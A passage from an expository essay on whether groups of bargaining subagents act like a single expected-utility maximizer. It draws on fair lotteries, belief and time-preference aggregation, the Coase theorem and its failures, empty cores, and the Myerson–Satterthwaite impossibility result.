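Bradley and Stefánsson reach similar numbers by treating chances as goods with diminishing marginal value. If a 50% chance of getting the kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, tossing a coin is worth 1.2 kidneys in total, while giving the kidney to one patient outright is worth 1. In support, they argue that the same assumption would explain why people commonly prefer known odds to unknown odds. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) develops a decision theory in which the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened, so losing after a fair chance can be less bad than losing without one.

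Describing outcomes in finer detail, so that "Alice wins a fair toss" is itself an outcome, creates a problem for applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that makes it certain that Alice wins a fair toss. No such lottery can exist, because a toss that Alice is certain to win isn't fair.

Finer descriptions of outcomes can also explain away any apparent inconsistency. The new hire who paid the dean $60 to end up where he started could claim that a full professorship he has left and returned to is a different outcome from one he never left. His preferences would then contain no cycle. Similarly, the couple could treat "Atlanta after losing California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" as different outcomes. Their preferences would then satisfy independence, but we could no longer use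 their choice between Atlanta and Boston in one situation to predict their choice in the other.

The axiom becomes empty if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, so we have to distinguish outcomes only when there is a good reason to care about the difference. Fair treatment is a plausible reason, but having traveled in a circle isn't. The axiom alone then can't determine whether a preference is rational, because people must first agree on which differences count.

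For a group of subagents, it also matters who values fair tosses. If Alice and Bob do, the group's preference for them comes from its members and fits a weighted sum. If only the group does, it will prefer a fair toss to a biased official who was equally likely to favor either person, even though Alice and Bob, who care only about cake, are indifferent. The group might still maximize some utility function, but it would violate Harsanyi's assumption that the group is indifferent whenever its members are. So when subagents who want only cake give up some of it to have a toss, no finer description of the outcomes can make their choice maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

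## Subagents that disagree about facts or about time

The pizza contract works because John and David agree on how often each offer will come up. Suppose instead that they disagree about which of two cases they will face. In the first, they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and John gives way. In the second, they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, and David gives way. John is 80% sure they will face the first case, and David is 80% sure they will face the second. Whoever gives way loses 1 unit of utility, and the other gains 2. If both drop their vetoes, each expects to gain 0.2 × 2 and lose 0.8 × 1, so both refuse. Using a lottery to decide who drops his veto doesn't help. David would sign only if John's probability of dropping his veto were more than twice David's, and John would sign only if David's were more than twice John's, which can't both be true.

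The insurance that *Why Not Subagents?* suggests can make the contract work. If the utilities are in dollars, whoever gains from a swap can pay the other $1.50. Both then end up 50 cents better off whichever offer arrives, so their forecasts no longer matter. But if John and David have nothing to transfer, no contract about these pizzas would look better to both of them, so they keep their vetoes and the group's preferences stay strongly incomplete.

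### Betting on the weather

Disagreement can also create deals. Alice and Bob are about to get a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.2. If they share the cake, each gets 20. If Alice takes all of it when it rains and Bob takes all of it when it doesn't, each expects 0.8 × 30 = 24. Both prefer this bet to sharing, though neither cares about the weather. (The example adapts one from Critch and Russell, who have the two bet on the cake's color.)

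Critch and Russell showed that efficient contracts settle such bets as a matter of course. The supporting-hyperplane argument still applies when each subagent judges policies by its own beliefs. An efficient policy maximizes Alice's weight times the utility Alice expects, plus Bob's weight times the utility Bob expects. Each expected utility is a sum over the possible states, and what the group does in the rain affects only the rain terms. So when it rains, the group should maximize

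0.8 × Alice's weight × Alice's utility + 0.2 × Bob's weight × Bob's utility.

A subagent's effective weight in a state is therefore its initial weight times the probability it gave that state. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1/2, Alice's effective weight is four times Bob's if it rains, and Bob's is four times Alice's if it doesn't.

| Weather | Alice's effective weight | Bob's effective weight | Score if Alice gets the cake | Score if they share | Score if Bob gets the cake |
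|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| No rain | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 10 | 12 |

Weights that don't depend on the weather can't produce this bet. With such weights, the group shares the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the same person whether or not it rains. Either way, someone ends up with 20 or less. A milder disagreement wouldn't lead to a bet, though. If the two beliefs were 0.6 and 0.4, each person would expect only 18 from betting, and with weights of 3 to 2 the group would share.

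After each observation, every subagent's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that observation, much as Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis, so the better forecaster gains influence over time. The result assumes that the subagents know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If learning how confident Bob is would change Alice's mind, she should update her beliefs before signing the contract.

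Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent of this kind and ran it in a small grid world representing a frozen lake. One of its two principals believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves failed 20% of the time and wanted it to reach goal 2. When the lake was not slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first principal's relative weight by a factor of 1/0.8, and after eight of them (a factor of about 6) the agent turned towards goal 1. When the lake was slippery, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell permanently to zero because it had considered failure impossible.

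Desai and colleagues also simulated the losing principal's expected reward at each step, because a principal who expects no future reward may want to end the cooperation. On the lake without slips, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, and then dropped sharply. The experiment confirms that the algorithm settles bets as the theorem predicts, but the principals did not negotiate a policy or have a chance to back out of one.

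### One belief for the whole group

A standard expected-utility maximizer has one set of beliefs and a separate utility function. Alice and Bob's group can't fit this description and respect unanimity unless it ignores one of them. The plan "Alice gets the cake if it rains, and otherwise nobody does" is worth 24 to Alice and 0 to Bob. A lottery that gives Alice the cake 80% of the time and otherwise gives it to nobody, at odds they both accept, is worth the same to each of them. Both are indifferent between the plan and the lottery, so the group must be too. It must then put the chance of rain at 0.8, unless it places no value on Alice's getting cake. The same argument with Bob as the recipient puts the chance at 0.2, unless the group places no value on Bob's getting cake. Since the group can't assign both probabilities, it must place no value on one of them getting cake.

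Economists have proved this in general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They showed that such a procedure must copy one member's beliefs if it adopts any belief that all members share and always leads to an efficient result. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) used Savage's framework, where an agent's preferences reveal both its probabilities and its utilities. Weak unanimity conditions again lead to a dictator. A stronger condition, that the group must prefer whatever helps some members and hurts none, rules out even dictators, so there is no solution. There are exceptions, such as Harsanyi's case, where all members have the same beliefs.

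One way out is to stop treating every unanimous preference as binding. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. Each is also at least 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both want to fight. But they can't both be right about their chances, and their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, since the two men agree only because they hold opposite values and opposite beliefs.

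Gilboa and colleagues require the group to follow its members' preferences only when the members agree on the probability of every event that matters to the choice. This restriction lets the group have a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, each of which must be a linear combination of the members' own.

The bet on the cake is spurious in the same way. For any single estimate of the chance of rain, Alice's and Bob's expected utilities under the bet add up to 30, whereas sharing gives a total of 40. At a chance of 1/2, each would expect only 15. A planner looking after Alice and Bob could reasonably refuse to arrange the bet, but if they can write contracts, they don't need the planner's approval. Gilboa and colleagues say they aren't arguing against the duel, only against using the men's agreement to justify it. Their proposal therefore helps someone who wants to build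 a group with coherent beliefs, but it doesn't show that contracting subagents would become one, because the group has to turn down a deal that all its members want in order to keep its single belief.

Averaging beliefs also causes trouble when news arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds a third possibility to the duel, that the second man has a better weapon:

| Possibility | First man's belief | Second man's belief | Average |
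|---|---|---|---|
| First man is stronger | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Second man is stronger | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Second man has a better weapon | 10% | 70% | 40% |

Both men then learn that there is no better weapon. If the group applies Bayes' rule to its averages, it concludes that the first man is stronger with probability 50/60, or 83%. But if the men update individually, their probabilities are 94% and 50%, which average 72%. With the utilities in Dietrich's version, the duel is worth about 0.08 to the group at 83% and −0.19 at 72%. So the group would plan to fight if it learned this, but would refuse after learning it.

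Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid such reversals only by taking a geometric average of its members' probabilities. To do this, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Ruling out a possibility leaves the ratios among the others unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the group averages first or updates first. In the duel, both orders give 80%. The group must then accept an even weaker unanimity condition, which binds it only when its members share all their beliefs.

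A group with a memory can instead reweight its members' beliefs by the probability each gave the news beforehand. The first man gave it 90% and the second gave it 30%. If the group now weights their updated beliefs 3 to 1, the weighted arithmetic average is 83%, as Bayes' rule requires. The weights shift in the same way in Critch and Russell's theorem, but here the shift changes only how much each man's beliefs count, not how much his interests count. Dietrich's theorem excludes this option because it requires the group's preferences to depend only on its members' current preferences.

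### When pooling benefits every subagent

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) also uses the geometric average, but its probabilities represent goals. The paper models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes the agent tends to bring about. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, a choice that reflects how developers train language models. A weighted sum of these utilities corresponds to a geometric average of the distributions. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the averaged distribution than under its own.

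Suppose John's distribution is 90% sausage, 9% pepperoni and 1% anchovy, and David's is the same with pepperoni and anchovy swapped. With equal weights, the geometric average is about 94% sausage and 3% each of the others. Each man's expected utility rises from −0.36 to −0.32, because the geometric average gives more weight to the pizza they both like best. An ordinary average would give 90%, 5% and 5%, and each man's expected utility would fall to −0.45.

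Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average of the subagents' probability distributions can never help one subagent without hurting another. Using such an average is equivalent to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide. Geometric averages can benefit every subagent, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the average lies between the subagents' distributions, so at least one subagent's favorite outcome gets a lower probability than that subagent gives it. For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits them all. An agent made of subagents can also gain from joining a larger group while one of its own subagents loses.

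This limits how far one can build a large agent from smaller ones by mutual benefit alone. It is much weaker evidence about real neural networks because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the subagents in their theorems needn't correspond to any identifiable part of a trained model.

### Different degrees of patience

Subagents can agree on the facts and still differ in how much they care about the future. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values a unit of utility in the next period at 0.9 of a unit now, and one in the period after that at 0.81. Suppose a patient subagent has a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one has 0.5. Both get the same utility from whatever the group consumes, and the group gives them equal weight.

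| Periods from now | Value to the patient subagent | Value to the impatient subagent | Group's average | Group's discount factor for the latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

The group becomes more patient about delays that are further away, because the impatient subagent gives the distant future little weight, so the average depends increasingly on the patient one. This leads the group to change its plans. Suppose it can have 10 units in the next period or 14 in the period after. Today these are worth 7.0 and 7.4 to the group, so it plans to wait. When the next period comes, they are worth 10 and 9.8, so it takes the 10. The group switches even though the patient subagent preferred to wait and the impatient one preferred the 10 throughout.

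The inconsistency also arises with unequal weights. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, proves that whenever members' time preferences differ, every efficient way of combining their utility functions is time-inconsistent unless it follows one member alone. In a 2011 version of the paper, they suggest that this may also explain inconsistent behavior in individuals, if a person's decisions combine several motives with different degrees of patience.

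*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment in which subjects acted as planners for groups whose members discounted the future differently. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, meaning that they were less patient about immediate delays than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Roughly a third maximized only total payoffs, while the others also cared about how the payoffs were distributed. Because the planners made the decisions, the experiment doesn't show what the group members would have agreed to among themselves.

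Millner and Heal (2016) point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the theorem also depends on a strong definition of consistency, which requires the group to rank future prospects in the same way at every date. If the ranking may change, the group can stick to its plans by multiplying each subagent's weight by that subagent's discount factor every period. In the example, the weights would move from 50–50 to about 64–36 in favor of the patient subagent by the next period. The group would then value the 14 units at 10.6 and wait as planned. The formula matches Critch and Russell's, with discount factors in place of probabilities.

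Millner and Heal defend these shifting weights with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. If a planner returned after ten years and again gave the twins' futures equal weight, he would have reason to give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A planner who kept to the original division would leave the savings alone. Subagents that make contracts are like the second planner if something holds them to their first plan.

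### An agent with no separate beliefs

An efficient contract makes Alice and Bob's group act as a single agent. Critch and Russell show that the group's policy would be optimal for an imaginary agent who thinks a coin toss has already decided which of two worlds it lives in. In one world, the odds are as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Bob. The initial weights are the odds of the toss. Rain is evidence that the agent is in Alice's world, so when it rains, the agent starts to favor her. The agent follows Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility, but an observer couldn't infer a single chance of rain from its choices, because it acts as if the chance were 0.8 when the prize is cake for Alice and 0.2 when the prize is cake for Bob.

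John and David's vetoes fit the same description. With equal initial weights, John counts for more if they have mushroom, and David counts for more if they have anchovy. The group therefore keeps mushroom when offered anchovy and keeps anchovy when offered pepperoni, yet prefers pepperoni to mushroom. No single ranking of pizzas fits this cycle. The choices make sense only if the utility of a pizza depends on which offer arrived.

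If the subagents keep disagreeing, the single agent also comes to resemble one of them. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient subagent's relative weight grows by a factor of 1.8 each period. If the contract began with equal weights, the patient subagent's weight is more than 350 times the other's after ten periods, and the single agent acts almost entirely on the patient subagent's preferences.

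## What it costs to reach a deal

So far, John and David have agreed on the odds, written the terms and drawn the random numbers without spending any money, time or effort. The best-known result about bargaining under these conditions is the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase.

Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counts dozens of versions of the theorem, many of them inconsistent with each other, and offers one he considers valid. In his version, if agents are rational and bargaining is free, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever has the rights at the start. That outcome will be the same regardless of who starts with the rights if, roughly, an extra dollar is also worth the same to everyone and nobody runs short of dollars.

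*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists five conditions for free bargaining: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties. Transaction costs are everything the parties spend on finding, negotiating, writing and policing a contract.

The pizza example shows why it matters whether utilities are in dollars. Suppose the kitchen has run out of sausage and David has the right to choose. He picks anchovy, which is worth 3 to him and 1 to John. If those utilities are in dollars, John can pay him $1.50 to pick pepperoni, which leaves David with $3.50 of total value and John with $1.50. If John has the right to choose, he picks pepperoni, and David won't pay enough to change his mind. They eat pepperoni either way, and the right to choose affects only how much money each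 has afterwards.

Without money, David sticks to anchovy because he prefers it to any other pizza or lottery. Both choices are efficient, but anchovy maximizes a weighted sum of utilities only if David's weight is at least 2/3, and the other choice does so only if his weight is at most 2/3. So even when bargaining is free, we can't tell which utility function the group will have until we know who had which rights.

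Coase was more interested in what happens when bargaining is costly. As Medema recounts, Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, used the costless case as a convenient fiction to show that the taxes economists recommended for polluters would be unnecessary in their own frictionless models. He spent about two-thirds of the article on a different approach, comparing markets, firms and governments as costly ways of coordinating people. According to Hovenkamp (2015), Coase saw bargaining costs as the main obstacle to the efficient use of resources.

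### Rights and money among subagents

Subagents may be able to have property rights even without courts or land registries. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013) describes property rights as the default position from which bargaining starts. John and David's default is the pizza they already have, and each has the right to veto a change. Inside a single mind or machine, the default would be whatever the system does when its subagents fail to agree.

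That default may be unclear. If two drives each expect to win when talks fail, each will demand at least what it expects to win, and the demands may add up to more than there is to divide. But Bar-Gill and Engel tested in an experiment whether the theorem needs clear rights, and their results suggest that rights have only a limited effect on efficiency. Vague rights seem to be one of the less serious problems, at least among people.

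Finding a currency is harder. John and David have been using the random draw as theirs. In the contract for uneven offers, David loses 0.0075 and John gains 0.015 for each additional percentage point of probability that David drops his veto. This rate stays the same however many points they have already traded, so probability works much like money. But they can trade only a limited amount, since David can't drop his veto more than 100% of the time. And when David has the right to choose and already has his favorite pizza, John has no probability to offer him.

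### Gaps that aren't worth closing

In that contract, John drops his veto and David drops his with probability 1/3, and each expects to gain 0.25. Suppose that negotiating and policing it has a cost for each of them:

| Plan | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the vetoes | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Sign, at no cost | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| Sign, at a cost of 0.1 each | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Sign, at a cost of 0.3 each | 2.45 | 1.20 |

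At a cost of 0.3 each, both are better off not signing. Changing the probability doesn't help, because they can't both gain more than 0.25. So the group rightly keeps its strongly incomplete preferences.

John and David's strategy isn't dominated, because a strategy is dominated only if a better one is available, and they can't make a contract for free. It would look dominated to an observer who counted only pizzas and ignored the cost of contracting. Given that cost, a group of contracting subagents will make the contracts that gain them more than they cost and forgo the rest. Where the possible gains are too small to justify a contract, no single utility function describes what the group does.

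The width of the band depends on how often the contract applies and who does the paperwork. If John and David each lose 0.3 utility doing the paperwork once and use the contract on two evenings, each gains 0.5 from it, so they should sign. Suppose instead that John does all the paperwork and loses 0.6. If David drops his veto with probability 0.6, David gains 0.05 and John gains 0.65, which leaves John 0.05 ahead after the paperwork. If David has to do all the paperwork, no contract is worth signing, because he would lose 0.6 and John would refuse any contract that gained David more than 0.375.

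Some subagents may dislike the deal itself. If David hates the idea of settling dinner by a random draw, and would give up 0.4 to avoid it, he will refuse even a free contract. His dislike counts against the deal just as paperwork does, but a better negotiator or a cheaper lawyer can't reduce it. The group's preferences then stay incomplete because a member objects to the available way of completing them.

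Sudhir concludes that such frictions make a group less agent-like by degrees. He suggests modeling agents with limited reasoning ability as markets with transaction costs. A group that adds no frictions of its own would then be as much of an agent as its members are. Comparing a group with its members seems fairer than requiring perfect coherence, which the members may not have either.

Counting costs can also make the argument impossible to test. If every missed gain is taken as proof of a hidden cost, nothing could show that subagents had passed up a worthwhile gain. Medema notes that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi was calling the Coase theorem a tautology in 1968. The argument can make predictions only if someone measures the costs without inferring them from the deals that didn't happen.

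### The number of clauses

A deal also takes more work to reach when the contract has to cover more situations. Suppose a contract has one clause for each pairing of a pizza the group might have with a different pizza someone might offer. It needs 20 clauses for five pizzas and 9,900 for a hundred. Each yes-or-no fact that affects the right choice, such as whether there are vegetarians in town, doubles the number of clauses. With ten such facts, the five-pizza contract needs 20,480 clauses, and with twenty it needs about 21 million.

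Meanwhile, each clause becomes less valuable because its situation is less likely to arise. If ten facts divide the future into 1,024 equally likely cases, a clause that gains each man 0.25 in one of them has an expected gain of only about 0.00024 for each. They should leave it out unless that gain outweighs the effort of writing it.

John and David could replace all the clauses with one rule, such as "take the pizza with the higher weighted sum of our utilities, counting David's twice as much as John's", and another for ties. So a weighted sum can be a shorter way to write a contract as well as a description of what an efficient contract achieves. But the rule works only if they know each other's utilities. That takes more measurement than writing out the clauses would, and each man has a reason to exaggerate what he stands to lose.

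### Three firms that can't settle

With three or more subagents, bargaining can go wrong even if it costs nothing. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described a laundry, C, and two factories, A and B, whose pollution harms it. Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, sets out their numbers before replying to them:

| Firms that cooperate | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
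| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The three firms make the most, $40,000, when C pays A and B to close. If any two firms cooperate and the third works alone, the total is $39,000. Suppose the three agree on $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C. B and C then get $35,250 together, but they could make $36,000 without A. If they leave and split the gain equally, C gets $25,875 and A goes back to $3,000. A and C could now make $31,000 together, which is $2,125 more than they have. If C leaves to join A, B can win A over with a better offer, and then C can return to B.

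No other division of the $40,000 would prevent this. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must get at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These amounts add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need at least $41,000. In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no subset of members can improve on by leaving, and here it is empty. *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992) quotes Aivazian and Callen's conclusion that the Coase theorem "cannot be proved if the core of the game is empty".

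Coase accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about what the firms would do. He calculated that if pairs keep forming in the same order and always split their gains equally, average profits settle at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. All three firms earn less than under the three-way agreement, so they have a reason to make that agreement last.

Coase also pointed out that a contract anyone can abandon at will is a peculiar one. The firms could agree that if A or B reopens, it must pay C $10,000 per period, and that C must pay $20,000 per period to any firm it leaves out of a two-party deal. No firm would then gain by leaving. He ended by comparing the detailed study of worlds without transaction costs to divining the future from the entrails of a goose.

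His penalties make an agreement stable only if something enforces them, and they don't determine who gets what. If B and C had signed a binding contract first, at $10,125 and $25,875, A would have been left with $3,000. The three could still agree to close both factories and share the extra $1,000, but if they shared it equally, A would end up with about $3,333 instead of the $4,750 in the original agreement. So the group reaches the frontier, but its weights depend on which members signed a contract first.

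### Staying away from the table

Coase's solution also assumes that all three firms take part. Dixit and Olson argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997) that if agreements are really voluntary, each agent first decides whether to join the negotiations, and only those who join then bargain.

Suppose three subagents could build something that costs 5 and is worth 3 to each of them, whether or not they help pay for it. If all three join the negotiation, they build it, split the cost equally, and each gain 3 − 5/3, or about 1.33. If one stays away, the other two still build it, because it is worth 6 to them together. They gain 0.5 each, and the absentee gains 3.

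The result depends on what the subagents expect of each other. If exactly two attend, the group gets the project and no one gains by changing only their own choice. If nobody attends, no one gains by turning up alone. If all three randomize in the same way, each attends with probability 3/8, and they build the project only about 32% of the time. Larger groups can do much worse. Six subagents, with a benefit of 4 each and a cost of 10, build it about 9% of the time when they all randomize in the same way.

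Dixit and Olson also find that outcomes in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and they show that very small transaction costs are enough to prevent the efficient outcome. They suggest a form of coercion as a remedy.

Excluding non-payers doesn't always solve the problem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) study goods that a group can restrict to members, and find cases in which some agents do better by staying out while the others build the good, then negotiating for access. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen report that negotiations between two players always lead to efficiency in their model, but that with more than two players and voluntary participation, some situations have only inefficient solutions.

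When Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's setup in the laboratory, the groups fell short of full efficiency by less than the theory predicts, particularly when they were large. People are apparently more willing to take part than Dixit and Olson assumed.

A committee with vetoes is less exposed to this problem, because the others can't go ahead without the absent member. But the veto also lets each member hold out for a larger share. Parts of a single system may be unable to stay out, which would amount to the sort of coercion that Dixit and Olson recommend.

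### Promises that leave the group worse off

Binding promises can do harm even with only two subagents and no costs. In 2005, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie analyzed games in which players can first promise each other payments that depend on how they play. They showed that these promises don't always lead to efficient play, even when everyone knows everything about the game.

To see how, suppose Alice runs a market stall, which can be small or large, and Bob decides whether to open one beside it or work elsewhere. Their profits in dollars are:

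| Alice's stall | Bob opens a stall | Bob works elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Alice 5, Bob 5 | Alice 7, Bob 1 |
| Large | Alice 4, Bob 0 | Alice 6, Bob 1 |

A small stall is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so Bob opens his and they earn a total of $10, the highest in the table. Now Alice makes a binding promise to pay Bob $3 if her stall is small. This makes a large stall the better choice for her. Bob sees this and works elsewhere. Alice earns $6 and Bob earns $1, and she pays him nothing because her stall is large. Her promise has raised her profit by $1 and lowered the total by $3.

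Alice gains by making this promise as long as Bob makes none of his own, so they can't count on staying at $5 each. If they can renegotiate before Bob leaves, he can release her from the promise and pay her $2.50 to keep her stall small. Together they would then earn $10 again, but Alice would get $7.50 of it.

In Wentworth and Lorell's contracts, both men have to sign, so neither can use a contract against the other like this. Subagents that can also bind themselves alone don't have this protection. The rules for making offers also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players preserve more of a certain kind of efficient outcome if they take turns making offers than if they make them simultaneously.

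### Two people and $14

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested the Coase theorem in 1982. They put people face to face in small groups, showed them how much each possible outcome would pay, and let them make binding agreements to share the money. A coin toss picked a "controller", who could choose the outcome alone if the group failed to agree.

In one version, the controller could take $12 and leave the other person with nothing, or the two could cooperate and earn $14 in total. The theorem predicts that they will cooperate, and the great majority of groups chose the outcome with the highest total. But many controllers agreed to split the $14 evenly, at $7 each, although a self-interested controller should insist on at least $12.

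So these people were good at reaching the frontier under conditions close to the theorem's, but not quite for the reasons in the theorem. A shared belief in equal splits may have saved them from haggling over the extra $2. Soares relies on a similar idea of fairness to settle his subagents' disputes. Subagents without a shared idea of fairness would have to divide the gain in some other way, and might use up part of it in the process.

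### Whether AI will make deals cheap

If artificial agents can bargain at almost no cost, the band of unclosed gaps might nearly disappear. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, expect AI agents that act for people in markets to reduce transaction costs dramatically. Such agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost.

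Computing power, rather than time, would limit these agents. In one example from Shahidi and colleagues, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for longer. Agents could help people work out detailed preferences too, which would make matching procedures that need a ranking of thousands of options practical to use.

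The chapter also describes costs that could rise. If AI makes it easy to apply for a job with a customized letter, employers may receive so many applications that picking the right person becomes harder. Firms may make their prices more confusing to thwart agents that compare them. Each user can have a good reason to adopt an agent even if widespread adoption makes the market worse. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

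Shahidi and colleagues also note that an agent's price may rise with the stakes if its performance depends on how much computing power it uses. In bargaining, each side may then spend more just to keep up with the other, which improves neither side's position and makes the cost of a deal grow with its value. They expect the returns to extra computing power to diminish eventually, which would limit such a race. A patient agent can consider more offers because it loses little by waiting, but it also has less reason to settle.

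If AI cut John and David's costs from 0.3 each to 0.03, they would sign their contract and each gain 0.22 net. But the savings shrink when a contract has to cover more situations. Ten additional yes-or-no facts multiply the number of clauses by 1,024, which would cancel out a thousandfold fall in the cost of each clause. A general rule avoids this growth in clauses, if the subagents can agree on the utilities to put into it.

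Some transaction costs aren't labor costs. In slides for a talk, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) observe that many are, and that AI could lower those, but they cite as a counterpoint Kurt Vonnegut's essay about buying envelopes, in which he enjoys the errand. David, by contrast, dislikes the process when it involves a random draw. Faster software wouldn't change how either man feels.

The chapter is also about agents that represent separate people, and it reasons mostly from economic theory. Trials in which artificial agents trade and sign contracts give more direct evidence of how well they bargain. Subagents inside one system might communicate even more easily, but one that would accept a small payment could still claim to need a large one.

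## What subagents hide from each other

When the kitchen ran out of sausage and David had the right to choose, John paid him $1.50 to pick pepperoni instead of anchovy. The switch costs David $1 and is worth $2 to John, so any price between those leaves both better off. But if neither knows the other's figure, David can claim he won't switch for less than $1.90, and John can claim he won't pay more than $1.10. If both hold out, they eat anchovy and miss a combined gain of $1. Making negotiation easier won't help, because the obstacle is private information.

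### A secret on each side

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that two parties can't always avoid such losses. A seller owns one indivisible object and a buyer may want it. (David is the seller here, and the object is his right to choose.) They assume that:

- Each party knows its own valuation. The other knows only the range it lies in and how likely each part of the range is.
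- The two valuations are independent, and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure that a trade is worthwhile.
- Either party can walk away after learning its own valuation.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee that the buyer and seller trade if and only if the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

This covers every kind of haggling, auction and arbitration. Under any rules, a mediator could ask both parties for their valuations and then play their strategies for them. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, because the mediator plays as each would have played alone. By this argument, which economists call the revelation principle, it is enough to check incentive-compatible procedures, in which each party does best by telling the truth.

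Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are independently and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer values the object more half the time, by an average of 1/3, so a procedure that made every worthwhile trade would gain the two parties a total of 1/6 on average. Suppose instead that each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If the seller is honest, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 expects to gain 0.09 by offering 0.6 and 0.12 by offering 0.4. With the lower offer, he loses the deals with sellers between 0.4 and 0.6, but those added only 0.01 to his expected gain, and he saves 0.1 on every other deal. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than her valuation.

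Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium with this shading, in which the seller asks for two-thirds of her valuation plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two-thirds of his plus 1/12.

| Seller's valuation | Buyer's valuation | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Trade at about 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 | No trade, and they lose a gain of 0.2 |
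| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | No trade, and none was worthwhile |

The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average. This one produces a trade 9/32 of the time, with an average gap of 1/2 between the valuations, for an expected gain of 9/64. That is about 84% of the 1/6 expected if every worthwhile trade happened. Almost half of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

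An outsider could recover the rest by subsidizing honest reports. If the buyer paid the seller's valuation and the seller received the buyer's, neither could improve the price by lying. But each would then gain the full difference between the valuations, and the outsider would have to pay that same amount. The subsidy would average 1/6, as much as all the trading is worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy is enough.

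An outside broker who maximizes profit makes things worse by allowing a trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. The total gain falls to 1/12, half of what was possible, and the broker keeps half of that gain. So if a single third party sells traders the contracts they are missing, as Wentworth and Lorell suggested, and the traders' valuations are private, many worthwhile contracts will still go unsigned.

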